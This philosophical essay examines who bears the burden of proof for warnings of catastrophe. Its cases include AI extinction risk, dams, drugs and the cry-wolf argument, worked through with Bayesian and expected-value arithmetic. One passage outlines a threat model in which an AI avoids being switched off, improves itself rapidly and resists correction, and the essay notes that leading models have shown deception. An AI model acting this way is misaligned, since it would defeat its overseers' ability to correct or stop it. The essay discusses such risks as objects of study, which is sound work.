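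The philosopher Stephen Haller, in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2002), defends heeding some warnings of global catastrophe on Pascalian grounds. What he and Rendall take from Pascal is that the value of acting on a theory depends on the costs and benefits as well as on whether the theory is likely to be true. Rendall illustrates this with fire insurance that costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. One adviser puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. The combined probability is

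0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046,

so the insurance is worth $230 a year on average. The homeowner should buy it, even though the more credible adviser's figure makes it worth only $50.

The homeowner's case differs from the mugging because houses do burn down and insurers count how often. Rendall would apply the same reasoning only to a few catastrophes, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war, where there are good reasons to think one course more dangerous than another. He points out that Hans Jonas, who told people to heed the prophecy of doom, also required possibilities of disaster to be "well-grounded", unlike "mere fearful fantasies". So even these defenders of precaution expect the warner to give grounds for the warning.

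### Where a probability could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can supply a usable probability of human extinction from AI. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to everyone who would have used them. If the ban depends on a forecast, the forecaster has to be able to explain the probability.

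Past frequencies are one possible source of a risk estimate. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for setting premiums. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to judge whether someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

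A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often one should occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Some forecasters assume that AI will match humans once it uses as much computation as a brain. Even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control such an AI.

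Without records or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few on either side changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero.

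A track record may not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But if the events they forecast have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

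They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low. People are using high estimates to justify restrictions, so the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", and those who want restrictions have to defend their numbers.

### Not knowing is not safety

These arguments show that the probability is hard to know, not that it is low. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander calls it a fallacy to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain, and he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it. Cowen had written that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI either, and that society should "take the plunge".

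Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what was about to happen would hardly be a reason to relax. He also rejects an appeal to the record of a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which has killed humanity. Someone could reply that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution. That comparison is loose, because a species can disappear by evolving into its successor, but the comparison with past inventions also needs a defence.

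Alexander's own rule of assigning a 50% probability under complete uncertainty does not work well either. Someone who knew nothing about the aliens would have to give a 50% chance that they kill us, 50% that they trade with us and 50% that they fly past, which adds up to 150%. As Alexander accepts, his 33% estimate for extinction caused by AI needs its own argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid Cowen's conclusion and want governments to choose policies that help whether the danger is large or negligible. But they say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and it needs as much support as the forecasts they criticise.

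Price argues that a danger this large puts a heavy burden on people who want to dismiss it. As a rough upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI, he suggests the risk on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. But how probable a danger must be to justify action depends on the cost of the response as well as the size of the loss. A research programme that cost a millionth of the possible loss could be worthwhile at a probability of just over one in a million, if it would prevent the loss. A ban that cost a hundredth of the loss would need a probability above 1%. So Price can be right that nobody should dismiss the danger, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments have too little evidence for a ban.

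Narayanan and Kapoor say more about which responses a government should choose in their later *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk "speculative" if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research might settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. They put catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) in the same category. Calling a danger speculative does not mean it is small, however, and a 2% chance of an impact was well worth investigating. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes setting such risks aside as a separate category.

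Their May 2026 essay is mainly about people misusing AI. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but want stronger reasons for it when a government restricts an activity before any harm has occurred, when the rule falls on companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or when the government uses emergency powers to avoid the normal process. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software. They say that restrictions might give defenders some extra time, but that rival developers would catch up within months. Resilience seems a good answer to cyberattacks and perhaps to pandemics, because people would still be there to repair the damage. It would help much less against a system that could defeat every defence at once.

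### Evidence for rapid self-improvement

A doubter can also question one step in the warner's argument rather than the overall probability. Many warnings about AI rely on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at making improvements, and might soon leave humans far behind. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so people who predict one must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

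A machine could keep improving itself without ever getting much better. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10% to its original ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and they never total more than 20%, however many rounds there are. Progress would speed up only if later rounds brought larger gains or took less time.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. One is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that one slow stage, such as building new hardware, could hold up all the others. And in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce fairly steady improvements.

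Bengio writes that once a single system could match the best AI researchers, its owner could speed up progress by running hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. That might make up for ideas getting harder to find, although the copies would still have to share the chips needed for experiments. People can measure some of this, for example by checking how much each generation of AI shortens the work of building the next. Even if Thorstad is right about self-improvement, some dangers would remain. Swoboda and colleagues describe one in which people use AI to make a deadly pathogen, which does not require a superintelligent system.

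### More than a bare possibility

Defenders of precaution usually accept the need to exclude invented dangers. They propose a plausibility test, which requires more than a story but less than proof. Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, would act without a precise probability if the possible losses were massive and the cost of preventing them was not excessive. He also requires that people understand how the harm would happen and that the conditions for it are already building up.

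A warner would first have to describe a mechanism in enough detail for a critic to attack a particular step. Swoboda and colleagues do this for the argument that AI might escape human control. In this argument, developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. Whatever its goal, a system is likely to adopt others that help with almost any goal, such as avoiding being switched off. It then improves itself rapidly and resists attempts to correct it, and by then humans can no longer overpower it.

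An argument with many steps can sound more convincing than it should. If someone warning of a catastrophe gives each of five steps an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A critic who gives each step a 20% chance would get about 0.03%, roughly a thousand times less. Other routes to the same catastrophe would add to both totals.

The warner would also need evidence that some of the steps really happen. Rendall borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of television broadcasts that attract dangerous visitors from space. It has a mechanism of sorts, but there is no evidence that anyone is out there to receive the signals. Warnings about AI have more evidence to support them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, though they see it as an engineering problem.

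Richards and colleagues would wait for further signs, which they call "checkpoints", before making the risk of extinction a priority. One is an economy so fully automated that an AI system could survive without people to mine its materials and build its power stations. Another is autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. A checkpoint is useful only if governments still have time to act once it appears, and Bengio warns that laws and treaties can take years or even decades.

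Finally, independent experts would have to find the danger credible. They need relevant knowledge and must have examined the mechanism themselves, since ten people who have accepted the same essay are not much better evidence than one. They don't all have to agree. Price notes that major figures are on both sides of the argument about AI. Their disagreement would rule out a claim of proof, but the danger could still be plausible.

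A danger that passes the test may still be unlikely, and a burdensome precaution would need more support than a minor one. But some warnings that pass the test would fail under a strict burden of proof. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had a mechanism, partial evidence and the right expertise, but they couldn't prove that the booster seals would fail.

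## The case against a general burden on either side

Both rules described so far let one side win by staying silent. Dare and Kingsbury think both are usually mistaken. They accept an unequal burden of proof only where it serves the purpose of the discussion, which it normally doesn't when the purpose is to find out what is true.

### Trials, debates and inquiry

Formal debates are meant to show skill in arguing. Under the Auckland Debating Association's guidelines, adjudicators must let an argument stand until the other team rebuts it, however weak it is, and cannot penalise an error that nobody has pointed out. These rules make sense in a contest between speakers, but they would be a poor way to decide whether a dam is safe, because a mistake about the rock matters just as much if the other side misses it.

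Courts care about other things besides the truth. Police in New Zealand found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, who led a campaign to reform the marijuana laws. They claimed to have smelled it on him. The judge concluded that they had searched him without good reason, as part of a general sweep, and dismissed the charge. A court interested only in the truth would have admitted the evidence and dealt with the police separately. The prosecution's burden of proof likewise protects people's rights, even though some guilty people go free.

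In science and philosophy, people should consider good evidence against their own view even if their opponents haven't noticed it. Someone who treats one view as the default holds it to a lower standard than its rivals, and may take longer to notice if it is wrong.

Leaving evidence out can sometimes help people find the truth. Women made up 5% of the musicians in the top five American orchestras in 1970 and 25% in 1990. Economists attribute part of the change to auditions behind a screen, which stopped judges from considering an applicant's sex. But the screen hides the same fact about every applicant, while an unequal burden of proof is more like a screen for only half of them.

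Dare and Kingsbury think that new and established theories need equally good evidence. Scientists often say that the burden lies on whoever proposes a new theory, but Dare and Kingsbury think this confuses the standard with the amount of work left to do. Supporters of an established theory can usually point to evidence that other people have already collected, while supporters of a new one have to start from nothing. The same distinction applies to warnings. A warner who contradicts a century of bridge engineering has a lot of evidence to overcome, while one who contradicts a feeling that a new technology will be fine may have very little, even if nearly everyone shares that feeling.

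### The bacterium that causes ulcers

Dare and Kingsbury use a medical example to show the harm an unequal burden can do. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and they treated patients with bland food, antacids and later drugs that reduce acid. In 1983 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to report a link between ulcers and a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In one of Marshall's studies, every participant with a duodenal ulcer carried it. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected his report for its annual meeting that year, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions.

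Marshall swallowed the bacteria to give himself gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. In 1988 he and Warren ran a double-blind trial that compared antibiotics with the standard treatment and clearly showed the bacterium's role. The US National Institutes of Health took another six years to recommend antibiotics as the default treatment. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had required overwhelming evidence against the acid theory before they would give it up.

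Dare and Kingsbury also report a defence of the doctors. Acid-reducing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, whereas the first widely used antibiotic for the infection had known side effects, some of which resembled the disease. They concede that the doctors may therefore have been reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before changing the treatment.

This concession is limited, because the 95% figure counts ulcers that healed during treatment but doesn't account for those that came back afterwards. The figure is also a reason for caution about prescribing antibiotics, not about believing that bacteria caused ulcers. Keeping Marshall's report out of a conference didn't protect any patients from side effects. Doctors could have given the new theory a fair probability and tested it quickly while continuing to prescribe the old drugs.

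### When the precaution is dangerous too

Dare and Kingsbury base their exception for safety on the case of the handyman and the borrowed ladder. They sum up the reason as "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". Aijaz and colleagues explain the case by an imbalance in expected utility, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability.

Now suppose the house is on fire, and the handyman is upstairs with the same ladder leaning against the window. He thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break and kill him, and a 40% chance that he will die if he waits for the fire brigade, so he should climb down. Anyone who wants to keep him off the ladder would have to show that it is more than 40% likely to break. He knows no more about the ladder than before, but staying off it is now much more dangerous.

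So the exception depends on how much harm refusing would do, and calling something a safety question does not settle who bears the burden of proof. *Science for the Environment* (2011) recounts an example from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who thought slight evidence of harm was enough for a doctor to restrict a new drug for morning sickness, because the patient and the pharmaceutical industry would both survive without it. The same evidence would be a poor reason to withhold the only treatment for a fatal disease. Emptying the reservoir behind a suspect dam might be an easy decision in a wet year and a very hard one in a drought, when a city has no other water.

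*Science for the Environment* is mainly about how policies that guard against one kind of error can make others more likely. In statistical testing, for example, a researcher who compares a new chemical with an old one usually starts by assuming that the new one is no more toxic, and gives up that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. A small study will often miss a real difference, so a dangerous chemical may pass. The researcher can instead use an equivalence test, which assumes an important difference unless the data show that any difference is small. A small study will then often fail to clear a harmless chemical. Either way, a study too small to settle the question leaves the starting assumption in place, and a careless reader may mistake this for a finding.

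When both choices carry serious risks, people have to compare the expected losses, as the C/L rule does for a precaution with a known cost. They may then conclude that one side should bear a heavier burden of proof, but they cannot assume this without making the comparison.

### Who has the facts, and who has a reason to hide them

Dare and Kingsbury also allow an unequal burden in some inquiries that do aim at the truth, if the imbalance makes people more likely to find it. Their two examples are a used car and an income tax return.

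The seller of a used car knows its faults better than any buyer, but has a reason to keep quiet about them. Under the traditional rule of *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), the buyer is responsible for finding out what is wrong with the car. This puts the burden on the person with the stronger incentive to look. Laws against misrepresentation also help, but enforcing them across many small sales would be expensive.

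Tax law does the opposite and makes the taxpayer prove his taxable income, because he knows what he earned and keeps the records. If he can't or won't prove it, the tax collector's estimate stands.

The developer of a dam or an AI system resembles both the car seller and the taxpayer, because it holds most of the facts and profits if nobody finds a fault. The public would have to investigate for itself if the developer were treated like the car seller, but the developer would have to produce its records if it were treated like the taxpayer.

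The tax rule seems to fit better. A car buyer can take a test drive, bring a mechanic and walk away from the sale. People who live below a dam cannot drill into its foundations, and they may not be able to move. Outsiders can test a released AI system, but they usually cannot inspect its training records, and nobody can opt out of a worldwide catastrophe.

However, a taxpayer also has a reason to hide the truth. Tax authorities deal with this by auditing returns and estimating the tax owed when someone fails to file. If not filing meant paying no tax, few people would file. A burden of proof on developers would need the same safeguards. Someone with no stake in the project would have to check the records, and missing records would have to count against the developer.

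These tests don't put the same burden on every warner. An engineer who bases a warning on unpublished measurements is in the taxpayer's position, because nobody else can supply them. If her employer forbids her to release them, the employer should carry the burden instead. Someone who argues from published data has no special access, and readers can check the argument themselves. But a warner who sells flood insurance is somewhat like the car seller, and listeners should look for reassuring evidence that he may have left out.

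Neither test puts a special burden on a doubter who has no private information and nothing to gain, but they may put one on a consultant whom the dam company pays to be reassuring. Both tests depend on what people know and what they stand to gain, so either a warner or a doubter can be responsible for producing evidence.

### What a lack of evidence is worth

Disputes about the burden of proof often involve appeals to missing evidence. A doubter may say that nobody has found any danger, and a warner may answer that nobody has shown there is none. Philosophers since John Locke have called this reasoning an argument from ignorance and treated it as a fallacy.

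In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn proposed treating arguments from ignorance as ordinary evidence that can be weak or strong. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a very weak argument because we have little confidence in our ability to detect ghosts and little reason to expect that they exist (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006, *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*). "This drug is safe, because large trials found no toxic effects" has a similar form but can be a good argument, since the trials would probably have found such effects if the drug caused them.

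Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a clean result should reassure us. Let h be the probability that a chemical is toxic before anyone tests it. Let n be the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it detects a toxic chemical, and let l be its selectivity, the chance that it clears a harmless one. After a clean result, the probability that the chemical is toxic is

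(1 − n)h / [(1 − n)h + l(1 − h)].

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new chemicals are toxic, so h is 20%. A good test detects 90% of the toxic chemicals and clears 95% of the harmless ones. It clears 20 toxic chemicals and 760 harmless ones, so a chemical that passes has about a 2.6% chance of being toxic (20 in 780). A poor test that detects only 10% of the toxic chemicals clears 180 of them along with the same 760 harmless ones, so a chemical that passes still has a 19% chance of being toxic. Finding no evidence of danger therefore gives much reason to relax only if the test is good at detecting danger.

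Even after the good test, the remaining risk of 2.6% still justifies the precaution if the action threshold is 1%. A second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first test's, would lower the risk to about 0.3%.

People seem to treat such arguments as a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues, including some about the dangers of cloning, and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a listener should be. The average was 5.6 when the evidence came from a more reliable source and 3.2 when it came from a less reliable one. Arguments for a positive claim scored only slightly higher than arguments for a negative one (4.5 against 4.3). The ratings don't show that people adjust for these differences by the right amount.

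In the same paper's example, the organiser of a staff picnic says that a colleague named Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If everyone has replied to the invitation, Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied yet, we have learned almost nothing. Likewise, a lack of reported accidents at chemical plants is reassuring only if plants usually report their accidents.

This reasoning also applies to the warner's complaint that nobody has proved a technology safe. The lack of proof is evidence of danger only if a safe technology would probably have been proved safe by now. If a company has spent ten years trying to show that its technology is safe and failed, that is worrying. But if nobody knows how to test for the danger, safe and dangerous technologies will both lack proof, so its absence should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

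Some warners even treat the absence of evidence as a sign of danger. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought they were waiting for the right moment. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* examines his argument using Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Saboteurs might have kept quiet for a while, but quiet was even more likely if there were no saboteurs. If a quiet winter had a 50% chance with a plot and was nearly certain without one, it should have roughly halved the odds of a plot.

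### How sure a scientist needs to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that unequal burdens belong to inquiry as well as to decisions. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

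Rudner also asked what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before detonating the first atomic bomb, and why they had not required a higher one. He wondered whether they had framed the question this way at all.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence and let other people decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting it themselves. Suppose that tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. A scientist who doesn't know who will get the vaccine cannot know how bad a mistake would be, so no single probability is the correct threshold for declaring the batch safe.

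Rudner anticipated this answer. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for that was good enough. He was right that a scientist has to stop checking at some point, but a report of 2% still leaves much more of the decision to other people than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" does.

Reporting probabilities is harder when the evidence doesn't support a precise one. A scientist who thinks a risk is between 0.2% and 4% may have to decide whether to give a minister the range, a single figure of 1%, or the word "unlikely". Each may lead to a different policy, and the scientist can often guess which. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because they have to put their results into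 a form policymakers can use. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, and advisers can come closer to it by giving the range and explaining where it comes from.

Jeffrey himself noted that many statisticians thought that in some cases no numerical probability could be justified. One alternative was the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey called it a counsel of extreme pessimism. Wald had proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the rule leads to the same choice as assuming the least favourable probabilities. So a person who uses minimax to avoid guessing a probability acts as though the worst guess were correct.

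### Weighing both sides, and what to do when the weights are in dispute

Brian Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, would replace unequal burdens of proof with a direct comparison of expected harm. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in only one preliminary study. The studies suggest a 0.9 chance that pesticide A causes cancer and a 0.4 chance that pesticide B does. A regulator who assumed the worst until someone proved otherwise would treat both as certain carcinogens and spend equal effort controlling them. But if each pesticide would cause 100 cancers a year if carcinogenic, the expected numbers are 90 for A and 40 for B, so both deserve attention but A deserves more.

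In Tomasik's other example, paper mills bleach paper with chlorine, which produces dioxin, a very potent carcinogen in animals. Suppose someone invents a bleach that works as well and costs the same, but leaves unstudied by-products. A regulator who assumed the worst about them would see no reason to switch. Yet most chemicals are much less dangerous than dioxin, so the new bleach would probably be an improvement. Tomasik says his target is a popular, simplified version of the precautionary principle, and his examples don't refute rules such as Sachs's that let a proponent answer with evidence.

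Weighing both sides by the same standard can still justify great caution. Tomasik's example is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of materials and machines molecule by molecule. If it works, people could use it for billions of years, so they would lose comparatively little from a short delay, whereas a serious mistake might be permanent. He adds that careful developers cannot wait too long if reckless ones are ahead of them, and he would prefer international controls to a race. People who might die during the delay would dispute that there is no hurry, but their deaths should be counted in the same calculation.

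On this view, neither side is presumed right. A warner who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% and a doubter who puts it at 0.3% both have to defend their figures. This rule is fair for a discussion, but it doesn't always produce a decision. Suppose a regulator will take a precaution if the chance is above 1%. Giving the two estimates equal weight yields 1.65%, so the regulator takes the precaution, but giving the lower estimate 80% of the weight yields 0.84%, so the regulator doesn't take it.

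An institution has to do something while the dispute continues, because a product is either on sale or not. Courts therefore need rules for cases where evidence is missing. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes two conclusions that a court can draw in such cases. It may conclude that something is plausibly true or false, or it may apply a presumption about what to take as true, which allows the case to end even when the evidence cannot settle it.

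Hahn and Oaksford have doubted that legal ideas about the burden of proof belong in ordinary argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends the law as a useful model because courts have much practical experience with such disputes. The model seems most useful where an argument has to end in a decision, unlike an argument about nanotechnology between two friends at dinner.

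Expected-value reasoning can help an agency choose the default for unresolved cases. Suppose that 5% of the products in some category are dangerous, that selling a dangerous one does 50 units of harm, and that holding back a safe one does 2. Approving unresolved products would then do an expected 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units of harm per product, while holding them back would do 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so holding them back is the better default. If holding back a safe product did 5 units of harm, the expected harm from holding products back would rise to 4.75, and approval would be better.

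The default also affects how much testing manufacturers do, as it did under the old American law on toxic chemicals. Tomasik's method could account for this by counting the value of better information, but the regulator would then be choosing a burden of proof after all.

For a speculative catastrophe, the 5% in this calculation would be a guess. Legislators would have to rely more on what they can judge, such as what would be lost by waiting and who could run the missing tests. These considerations may justify putting the burden on a developer, but not on everyone who agrees with the developer.

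The claim that doubters have no general duty to disprove a risk therefore still holds, but doubt alone doesn't justify a decision that could expose other people to that risk. A retired chemist who finds a warning about a food additive unconvincing doesn't have to prove the additive safe. But if she sits on the panel that approves additives, she needs more than doubt about the warning to vote for approval, because her vote may put the additive into other people's food. If the manufacturer hasn't run the tests that would show whether the risk is below the action threshold, she can vote to keep the additive off the market.

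## Whether past false alarms discredit a new warning

The chemist on that panel may notice that the same people have warned about other additives and that nobody fell ill, and decide to ignore them this time. This is the cry-wolf argument, that a new warning deserves little belief because no harm followed the earlier ones.

Past false alarms can be good reason to doubt a new warning. Each time someone says a harm is likely and it fails to appear, that is evidence for the people who disagreed. Most listeners cannot check a warner's reasoning about rocks or viruses, so the warner's record may be the best evidence they have. A warner who keeps changing the date is even less credible. If a preacher says the world will end in March, then in June, and then "soon", he has replaced claims that failed with one that no quiet year can contradict.

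### What a false alarm counts against

A false alarm may count against the person who gave the warning, the theory behind it, or warnings of that kind in general. People often treat evidence against one of these as evidence against another.

Suppose that wolves attack on one night in 100, and that a bored boy is equally likely to shout whether or not there is a wolf. His shouts carry no information, so the chance of a wolf is still 1 in 100 after he shouts. The villagers can reasonably ignore him, but they have no reason to think the wolves have gone away. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with pundits who kept predicting the death of Fidel Castro. When a pundit turned out to be wrong, listeners should have gone back to estimating Castro's chance of dying from the actuarial table for a man his age. Losing trust in a warner removes only the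 weight his word had added, so the villagers can still examine other evidence, such as a fresh paw print, even if the boy is the one who brings it.

A theory can be wrong even if the person using it has never given a false alarm. Suppose ten engineers use the same model of how dams fail, all ten warn that a certain dam will collapse in a wet spring, and it holds. That failed prediction also weakens an eleventh engineer's warning if she relies on the same model. But the ten warnings amount to only one test of the model, and they give little reason to doubt an engineer who drilled into the valley wall and measured it.

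In the broadest version of the argument, people dismiss a whole class of warnings because earlier ones were false. For example, people who are not worried about AI sometimes say that earlier generations were afraid of railways and electricity. The strength of this argument depends on which warnings belong in the class. A Victorian doctor who thought that train travel caused madness was not predicting the end of humanity. Even a well-chosen class may prove less than people expect. Suppose it contains 100 independent warnings and none of them came true. If each had a 3% chance of coming true, the probability that all 100 would be false is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a rate above 3% is hard to believe. If each had a 1% chance, that probability would be about 37%, and it would take 299 false alarms to bring it below 5%. So if a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify acting, 100 false alarms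 in a row do not show that the next warning is safe to ignore.

### How much credit a warner should lose

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the loss. Let w be the probability of harm that the warner gives for each trial, and d the probability that the doubter gives. After n trials without harm, the odds on the warner's theory against the doubter's are the starting odds multiplied by

[(1 − w)/(1 − d)]^n.

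Alexander applies this to the war in Ukraine. Some commentators argued that people who feared escalation had been wrong, because Vladimir Putin had not started a world war when the United States sent Ukraine rocket launchers, then longer-range missiles, then fighter jets. Suppose that under one theory each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and under another the chance is 0%. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries without a nuclear strike should multiply the odds of the first theory by 0.98^3, or about 0.94. This lowers the probability of the theory that Putin might escalate from 50% to 48.5%.

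A warner who claims a high probability loses credibility much faster. If the theory gives a 90% chance of catastrophe per trial, three trials without one multiply its odds by 0.1^3, so a theory that started at 50% ends at about 0.1%. Alexander imagines a "Penny Panic" who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. A listener who considers Penny's 90% and their own figure of almost zero equally likely to be right would start with an estimate of about 45%. After three ordinary Republican terms, the estimate should be about 0.09%.

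Suppose a warner puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% each time, as in the earlier flood example. If he is right, there is a 36% chance that twenty warnings in a row will pass without a catastrophe, and it takes 59 warnings for that chance to fall below 5%. The 36% is not the probability that he is right, which also depends on the rival theory and the starting odds. If the rival theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 0% and the two start out equally likely, twenty warnings without a catastrophe lower the probability that he is right from 50% to about 26%. If the rival theory puts it at 1%, that probability falls to about 30%.

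At that point the listener thinks the warner is probably wrong, but she may still have to act on his warning. A 26% chance that the risk is 5% and a 74% chance that it is zero make an overall risk of about 1.3%, which is above a threshold of 1%. She should keep taking the precaution until 28 warnings have passed without a catastrophe, when the overall risk drops just below 1%.

In a modern version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he gives the same warning, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. The moral is that people should expect a run of false alarms before an unlikely catastrophe. Even if the boy's estimate was exactly right, there was about a 90% chance that no wolf would come on the first two days.

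The story is persuasive partly because of how it ends, though. If the boy was right, there was only a 14% chance that a wolf would come on any of the three days. In most villages like this one, nothing would have happened and the people in bed would have looked sensible. Staying in bed was a mistake because this wolf eats people, so the possible loss was enormous. In Roulston and Smith's version, where only sheep were at stake, the threshold was 10%, and the villagers could have believed the boy completely and still reasonably stayed in bed.

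### When the danger grows

Another of Alexander's replies to the cry-wolf argument concerns dangers that increase. In his example, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. His doctor tells him not to, because nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him against 250 mg, and later against 500 mg, and he survives both. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

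The doctor said only that nobody knew whether each dose was safe, not that it would kill the patient. Alexander argues that every drug becomes toxic at some dose, and nobody knew what that dose was for this drug. Suppose that the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 mg. The table gives the chance that each new dose kills a patient who has survived the previous ones. The last column is for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless throughout this range.

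| New dose | Chance of death if some dose in the range is certainly lethal | Chance of death if the drug may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 10% | 5% |
| 250 mg | 17% | 8% |
| 500 mg | 33% | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 100% | 33% |

Someone who starts from the last column should, after the patient survives 500 mg, raise the chance that the drug is harmless from 50% to 67%. The chance that the next dose will kill him has also risen, from 5% to 33%, because that dose goes much further into the untested range. The doctor's false alarms are therefore evidence that the drug is harmless, but the patient should still be more careful than he was at the start.

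Alexander calls the patient's reasoning a general argument against caution, because people could use it to dismiss any warning. Sensible people warn before harm is certain, so their warnings are usually early. He admits that he made the same mistake about President Biden. Republicans said in 2020 and 2022 that Biden had dementia, and each time Biden then gave a public performance that seemed to refute the claim. When they said it again in 2024, Alexander thought they had already discredited themselves. He puts an old man's chance of developing dementia at about 4% a year, so there was about an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years since Alexander last looked, regardless of why Republicans were making the claim.

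He sees the same reasoning in the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. Some opponents said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations, then about 10^24, and were now worrying about 10^25. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists, so the question is when it becomes dangerous, and it makes sense to keep checking. (A law that requires a test also does not predict that the model will fail it.)

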